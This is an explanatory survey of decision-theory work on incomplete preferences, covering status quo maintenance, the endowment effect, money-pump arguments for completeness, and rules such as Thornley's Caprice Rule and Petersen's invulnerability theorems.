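Handfield (2013) makes more modest use of the rule in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. He responds to Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who argue that "better than" is not transitive. Handfield suggests that rational agents might instead regard some of the options as incommensurate in value, and keep the status quo as a heuristic for avoiding suboptimal choices among them. This heuristic may be useful even if it doesn't protect the agent in every series of offers.

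Mandler states the thesis more strongly in his recent book than in his 2005 paper. In the opening chapter, he writes that incompleteness "does no harm" if the judgements an agent can make are transitive. He adds that an agent that declines swaps between incomparable options and accepts every offer it prefers will not end up with something worse than another trading strategy would have given it. According to the summary of a later chapter, Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, agents can shield themselves from harm "simply by maintaining the status quo" until they receive a clearly superior offer.

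These statements are correct if harm means ending with something worse than one had at the start. The claim about other trading strategies is not true in general, because a different strategy takes the agent from A to A+. It would be true if the agent were offered every option directly, whatever it had done before. The 2005 wording is more accurate because it limits the claim to simple environments.

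### Ownership and the endowment effect

Status quo maintenance interests economists partly because people behave this way. In many experiments, people demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Behavioural economists usually explain it by assuming that a person's preferences change with what they own.

Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this approach treats one person with different possessions as a set of different agents. For example, someone might prefer a mug to $5 when they own the mug, and $5 to the mug when they don't. An observer then can't infer their preferences in one position from their choices in the other, so many claims about preferences become impossible to test. Economists also can't judge whether a decision made the person better or worse off, since the standard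 changes with their possessions. Mandler argues that without such a judgement, economists can't predict well when people will change how they make decisions.

Incomplete preferences explain the same behaviour with preferences that stay fixed. Suppose a person is torn between valuing the mug at $3 and at $7, and trades only if the trade is worthwhile on both valuations. They will buy the mug for less than $3 and sell it for more than $7, just as Bewley's agent had different prices for taking on a bet and giving it up. Mandler describes a simple way to follow this procedure, which is to judge each proposed change by the valuation that makes it look worse, $3 when buying and $7 when selling. This explains the gap between the two prices without assuming that losing things is especially painful.

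By contrast, the consumer in textbook models has smooth indifference curves, with an exact rate at which they would exchange a little of one good for another. Such a consumer, having bought some of every good, would want to trade again if relative prices moved even slightly.

Mandler's explanation limits what people may choose. If someone gives up x for y and y for z, they must prefer z to x, so they should also give up x for z and refuse to go back. Mandler argues that one set of judgements can explain all of a person's choices over time, whereas behavioural economics risks becoming unfalsifiable by assigning a separate preference to each decision. This criticism is fair against a theory that allows any change in preferences when possessions change. It is weaker against a model of loss aversion that fixes how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain, because that model also restricts people's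 choices.

If incomplete preferences cause status quo maintenance, Mandler sees no reason why it should disappear, because it is consistent with self-interest. The second trading sequence qualifies this prediction, because people who often faced linked offers and knew about them in advance could gain by giving up the rule.

### Experiments on choosing and deferring

If forced choices hide gaps in people's preferences, people should choose more consistently when they are free not to choose. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, using two laboratory experiments at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and 2018. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different attractive features, such as a familiar brand or a wireless connection. One group had to pick a headset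 from every menu, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now".

Deferring could cost participants money. At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each participant and asked for a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they had chosen. Winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 of their £7 endowment in the first experiment and £0.50 of £8 in the second. Winners who switched from one headset to another lost £4 in the first experiment and £6 in the second, so deferring cost less than picking carelessly and switching later.

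Participants who could defer were generally more consistent when they did choose. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by deferring rather than by making conflicting choices. For most of them, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences, in which a person chooses only if one option on the menu is best and otherwise defers, fitted better than the standard theory. People who sometimes deferred also scored higher on an indecisiveness questionnaire. In the group that had to choose, indecisive people were more likely to choose inconsistently.

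Deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge. In the first experiment, participants could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have paid £1 for information. The second experiment removed that opportunity. People who defer also make fewer choices that could conflict, so the comparison depends on the measure of consistency, and the researchers used several. They also found some evidence that people in the forced group were learning their preferences and that the difference between the groups shrank during the experiment, so some gaps in people's preferences may have been temporary.

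The experiment supports Mandler's claim that choices can misrepresent what people judge to be better. It provides less evidence about status quo maintenance, because participants had no headset to keep when they faced the menus, and their choices did not affect which menus came later. Someone in the forced group who could not compare two headsets was in the same position as the arbitrary chooser.

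*Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, separates preference from choice in a similar way. It divides the theory of rational choice into preference theory and implementation theory, which concerns how to act on preferences that may have gaps. An agent can act on them conservatively, by keeping the status quo, or can be coherently arbitrary, by settling an open question arbitrarily and then choosing consistently with the answer. In the example, a coherently arbitrary agent could pick one exchange rate between freedom and security and plan by it. It would then avoid A− in the first sequence and A in the second, because a plan that maximises an Aumann utility is always maximal.

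The article uses this division to reinterpret the endowment effect and related behaviour, including the sunk cost effect, in which people persist with something because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists have usually attributed the endowment effect to loss aversion when people evaluate their options. The article attributes it instead to conservatism when people act on an evaluation that doesn't settle which option is better. The two explanations should give different predictions for people who can compare the goods easily. Conservatism wouldn't affect someone with a settled exchange rate between two goods, so they should accept any swap that beats that rate, whichever good they own. If losses weigh more than gains, the same person might still refuse.

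## How do philosophers' answers differ from the economists'?

Mandler asked whether an agent with incomplete preferences has some way of choosing that avoids harm. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, asks whether such an agent could end up harmed without ever choosing irrationally. Both answers can be yes. The two trading sequences from earlier are the A− sequence (A for B, then B for A−) and the A+ sequence (A for B, then B for A+). An agent that keeps the status quo ends the A− sequence with A. But if it could just as reasonably have made both swaps and ended up with A−, Gustafsson blames its preferences, even though it kept A.

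They also disagree about what counts as harm. Mandler counts any dominated outcome as a failure, while Gustafsson counts only exploitation, which means paying for something one could have kept for free. Gustafsson defends this narrower test with an endless series of offers. Each offer adds a little money, but anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay extra. Wherever a person stops, they forgo a sure gain from going one step further, even if their preferences are complete and transitive. If forgoing a sure gain were a sign of irrationality, simply wanting more money would be irrational. By Gustafsson's test, the agent that stays with A in the A+ sequence has done nothing wrong.

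### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson starts from the A− sequence, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but Gustafsson takes it to be irrational to make both when the agent knows the offers in advance. He uses three premises to find the mistake:

- **Decomposition.** If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.
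- **Separability.** Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, and not on options it has already passed up.
- **Independence of the future.** Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact do later, though it may depend on what the agent expects to do.

Separability implies that taking A− instead of B is not a mistake, because A is no longer available. Decomposition then implies that the mistake must be the swap of A for B. Since the agent's later choices don't affect whether that swap is a mistake, it is a mistake even if the agent goes on to keep B. Gustafsson generalises this into a rule of precaution, under which an agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something the agent does not prefer to that worse version.

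The rule protects the agent in the A− sequence, but it leads to a loss in a longer one. Let A−− be a worse version of A−, scoring 3 for freedom and 0 for security, and let B− be a worse version of B, scoring 1 for freedom and 4 for security. The agent holds A and receives up to four offers to swap it, in this order: A−, A−−, B, B−. Accepting any of them ends the series. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer.

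1. At the fourth offer it cannot compare A with B−, so it might end with either.
2. At the third offer, refusing B might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything better than B. Precaution requires the agent to accept B.
3. At the second offer, the choice is then effectively between A−− and B. The agent cannot compare these, so it might take either.
4. At the first offer, refusing A− might lead to A−− and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A−. Precaution requires it to accept A−.

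So the agent takes A−, even though it could have kept A by refusing every trade. In the A− sequence, an exploiter might only end up trading B for A, but in this one the agent's own reasoning forces the loss at the first step. If the gaps persist despite small changes in money, an exploiter can add rounds at the start and increase the agent's loss.

The argument requires gaps in preference that remain when either option is made slightly worse, as the gaps in the example do. It does not require anyone to have already ranked every pair of options. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it has never stored. This answers Aumann's worry about comparisons a person will never face, but not his worry about comparisons that are too complicated to judge.

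### Does it matter what the agent has passed up?

An agent that keeps the status quo ends the four-offer series with A. It refuses A− and A−− because it prefers A, and refuses B and B− because it cannot compare them with A. Foresight doesn't change this outcome, since the agent can predict at every stage that it will keep A. Gustafsson's reasoning works only if taking B− at the fourth offer, after refusing B, would not be irrational.

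Separability is the premise in dispute. An agent that keeps the status quo chooses differently between A− and B depending on which it holds. The two outcomes are the same either way, so if only those outcomes matter, rationality cannot require different choices. An agent can have a habit of keeping what it holds without violating separability, but the further claim that departing from the habit would be irrational does violate it. The same is true for an agent that lets past offers guide its choices. Mandler needs only a reliable habit, because that keeps the agent from harm, whereas answering Gustafsson requires the stronger claim that departing from the habit would be irrational.

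He defends separability by arguing that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost, so once A is gone, it should not matter that the agent could have had it. He adds that an agent that ends up with A− should regret giving up A, not its later choice, when it only turned down an option it did not prefer to A−. Elga's argument about Sally and the two bets relied on a similar idea.

The charge is weaker here than in ordinary cases of sunk cost. Someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket gives up a better evening, but an agent that keeps B because it once passed up A gives up nothing it prefers to B. This makes it reasonable to let past choices decide between options the agent doesn't rank, but it doesn't show that ignoring them is irrational.

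Decomposition also has a critic in Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose objection Gustafsson reports. Rabinowicz describes an agent torn between two complete rankings. One ranking supports swapping A for B and the other supports swapping B for A−, but both put A above A−, so the pair of swaps is irrational though neither swap is. The agent with scores for freedom and security fits this description. Gustafsson answers that judging the whole series irrational doesn't guide the agent at any moment, since it can only choose one step at a time. An agent that remembers the first swap could use that judgment at the second step, but then the second swap would be irrational, and separability, rather than decomposition, would be false.

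### Sophisticated and resolute choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as one where a series of choices serves a person badly although each choice seems well suited to their concerns. Philosophers' two standard responses are sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts their later choices and chooses now in light of them, and resolute choice, in which a person adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it.

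A sophisticated agent usually works backwards from the last choice, a method Gustafsson calls backward induction. This works smoothly when the last choice has a definite answer, but in both trading sequences it has none, because the options are incomparable. In the A− sequence, an agent that expects to keep B may accept the first swap, but one that expects to take A− must refuse it. In the A+ sequence, an agent that expects to take A+ should accept B, but one that expects to keep B may just as well stay with A. If the agent knows only that either final choice would be permissible, it can't predict which one it will make, so it has nothing to work backwards from.

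Precaution closes this gap. In its general form, it requires an agent to reject an option that might turn out worse than some possible result of the alternative, unless the alternative might also turn out worse than some possible result of that option. In the A− sequence it rules out swapping, so the agent keeps A. In the A+ sequence it rules out staying, because A is worse than A+ and swapping cannot lead to anything worse than A. A cautious sophisticated agent therefore avoids the dominated outcome in both sequences and fails only in the four-offer series.

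A resolute agent compares whole plans and picks a maximal one. In the A− sequence, it can plan to keep A, or to swap A for B and stop. In the A+ sequence, it can plan to end with B or A+, but not with A. In the four-offer series, it can plan to end with A or B.

Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects all of them as replies to money pumps. He argues that following a plan against one's present preferences is irrational. An agent that changes its preferences to suit the plan escapes the pump, but its original preferences still look irrational. An agent that makes itself unable to deviate, like Odysseus at the mast, has used an option that the original series did not include. In other versions, the agent cares about keeping to its plans for its own sake, but he thinks that having adopted a plan gives the agent no reason to care about this.

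The remaining version, the Conservative Approach, fits incomplete preferences best. The agent follows its plan as long as it does not prefer to deviate, so it never has to act against a preference. Gustafsson grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this approach, but he objects that deviating would not be irrational. Suppose the agent planned to keep A and has reached the fourth offer. Its only reason for not planning to take B− was that it could have planned to take B, and B is no longer available. Gustafsson is again assuming that options already passed up don't matter.

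### The Caprice Rule

Elliott Thornley, who writes about artificial agents, as do the other authors below, openly rejects that assumption. The policy in *There are no coherence theorems* is never to choose something worse than an option already turned down. An agent following this policy in the A− sequence ends with A or B, because after swapping A for B it must refuse A−. To do so, it only needs to remember that it gave up A.

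Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now chooses between X and Y, and the policy excludes X because X is worse than A. A conflict would arise only if the agent preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A. Both options would be worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have kept A. The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can predict its later choices.

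The policy alone does not make an agent immune to every money pump for completeness, although Thornley also writes that it does. In the four-offer series, an agent that has refused A− cannot take A−−, and one that has refused B cannot take B−. Refusing A− can then lead only to A or B, so precaution no longer forces the agent to accept A−. But the agent could still take A− straight away, because it has not yet turned anything down.

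Thornley's fuller version, the Caprice Rule, solves this problem with a second part that forbids following a plan when a better one is available. Taking A− at once is worse than refusing everything and keeping A, so the rule forbids it. In the A+ sequence, refusing B means ending with A when the agent could have ended with A+, so the agent must accept B. It may then keep B or go on to A+, since it prefers neither.

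This part of the rule needs foresight. The agent can refuse A− just by remembering A, but to accept B for the sake of A+, it must know that A+ will be offered later.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal rule of this kind and proves that it works in any finite decision problem. The rule builds on Strong Maximality, from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option to which it prefers another, then anything it regards as equally good as an eliminated option. If its preferences are transitive, the second step changes nothing and the rule selects the maximal options. The second step matters when preferences satisfy only Bradley's weaker requirement, Suzumura consistency, which forbids only those cycles of "at least as good as" that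 contain a strict preference.

Petersen applies this elimination to plans and adds a condition about the past. A plan is permissible if it survives elimination among the plans still available and no other surviving plan was more choiceworthy earlier. In the A− sequence, once the agent holds B, both keeping B and taking A− survive. Of these, only B was maximal at the start, so the agent keeps B.

Petersen's test is stricter than Gustafsson's. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and its rule never permits a sure loss or a missed sure gain. When there is no uncertainty, an agent that follows the rule can reach every maximal outcome and no others. It need not predict its own later choices, because the plans it finds acceptable at the start remain acceptable as it proceeds. Petersen calls this result unsurprising and extends it to problems involving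 chance. In those problems, the agent's preferences must stay fixed, and it must value a plan by weighting what the plan prescribes for each possible event by that event's probability. The probability of an event must also not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, unless the agent is sophisticated, meaning that it predicts its own later choices.

The theorems that involve chance assume precise probabilities, so they cover an agent whose preferences are incomplete because of its tastes, like the one torn between freedom and security, but not Bewley's agent, which has a set of priors. *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, a later paper listed on PhilPeople, looks for the most permissive rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

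Petersen's condition about the past violates separability, which Gustafsson's argument assumes, so these results do not directly refute Gustafsson. The theorems show that an agent that violates separability in this way can avoid every dominated outcome without changing its preferences.

### Does the agent complete its preferences in effect?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences do end up with dominated outcomes and have a reason to remove those gaps. They say an agent that vetoes any trade it does not prefer, as under status quo maintenance, would gain by committing in advance to fuller preferences. In the A+ sequence, an agent that commits to swapping A for B ends up with A+.

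Chance creates more such opportunities. Suppose the agent holds C, and a coin will decide whether it can swap C for A or for B. When the time comes it will veto either swap. Beforehand, though, it prefers a commitment to accept whichever offer arrives, because this amounts to the coin flip between A and B that it prefers to C. Having committed, it acts as if it preferred both A and B to C. (An agent that satisfies Negative Dominance would not prefer the commitment.)

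Thornley's answer is that an agent with incomplete preferences need not veto trades in the first place. Under the Caprice Rule it accepts B in the A+ sequence without any commitment to new preferences. In the coin example it has four plans:

| Plan | Average freedom | Average security |
|---|---|---|
| Keep C whatever happens | 3 | 3 |
| Swap only for A | 4 | 2.5 |
| Swap only for B | 2.5 | 4 |
| Swap for either | 3.5 | 3.5 |

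The rule excludes the plan of keeping C whatever happens and permits the other three plans. The agent gets the gain that Wentworth and Lorell point to and retains most of its freedom of choice.

Critics reply that a rule with memory in effect completes the agent's preferences. An agent that has swapped A for B will now reliably choose B over A−, and the critics ask how that differs from having come to prefer B. In Mandler's terms, the agent has acquired a new revealed preference but not a new psychological one. With a different history, it might still choose A− over B. Thornley suggests that a real preference requires more than reliable choice, such as a readiness to shift probability from the worse option to the better one whenever possible.

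The critics can then replace the final options with lotteries. Suppose that, after giving up A, the agent must choose between two lotteries, one with a 90 percent chance of A− and the other with a 10 percent chance, and that both give B otherwise. The first lottery has average scores of 3.8 and 1.4, both worse than A's, so the Caprice Rule excludes it and the agent shifts probability towards B. If the chances of A− are instead 60 and 40 percent, neither lottery is worse than A, and the agent may take either. So it behaves like an agent that prefers B in some of these choices and not in others.

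Petersen replies that one should look at what the agent was permitted to do at the outset. Once a mule that cannot compare hay with water starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone to the water. This is a fair defence of the claim that the preferences are still incomplete, but it will not reassure someone who cares only about what the agent does after it has set off. In any one series of choices that doesn't involve chance, some complete ranking would produce the same choices. Across separate series there may be no such ranking, since the agent can choose A over B in one and B over A+ in another, while always choosing A+ over A.

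Unforeseen offers raise a further difficulty. If the agent swaps A for B, expecting nothing more, and then receives a surprise offer of A−, it must keep B because it remembers A. Petersen proves a limit on how far such memories can narrow the agent's choices. If the outcomes can be sorted into classes so that any two are comparable when they share a class and incomparable when they don't, the agent's choice stays open between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. The running example does not meet this condition, because A+ is comparable with both A and C, which are incomparable with each other. The same will be true of most agents that weigh two considerations, so the limit covers fewer cases than it first appears to.

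### The rules compared

The table shows every holding that an agent starting with A might end up with if it knows both offers in advance. The dominated outcomes are A− in the A− sequence and A in the A+ sequence.

| Rule | A− sequence | A+ sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo at each offer | A | A |
| Pick arbitrarily between incomparable options | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Sophisticated choice, unable to predict the later pick | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
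| Sophisticated choice with precaution | A | B or A+ |
| Resolute choice of a maximal plan | A or B | B or A+ |
| Caprice Rule | A or B | B or A+ |
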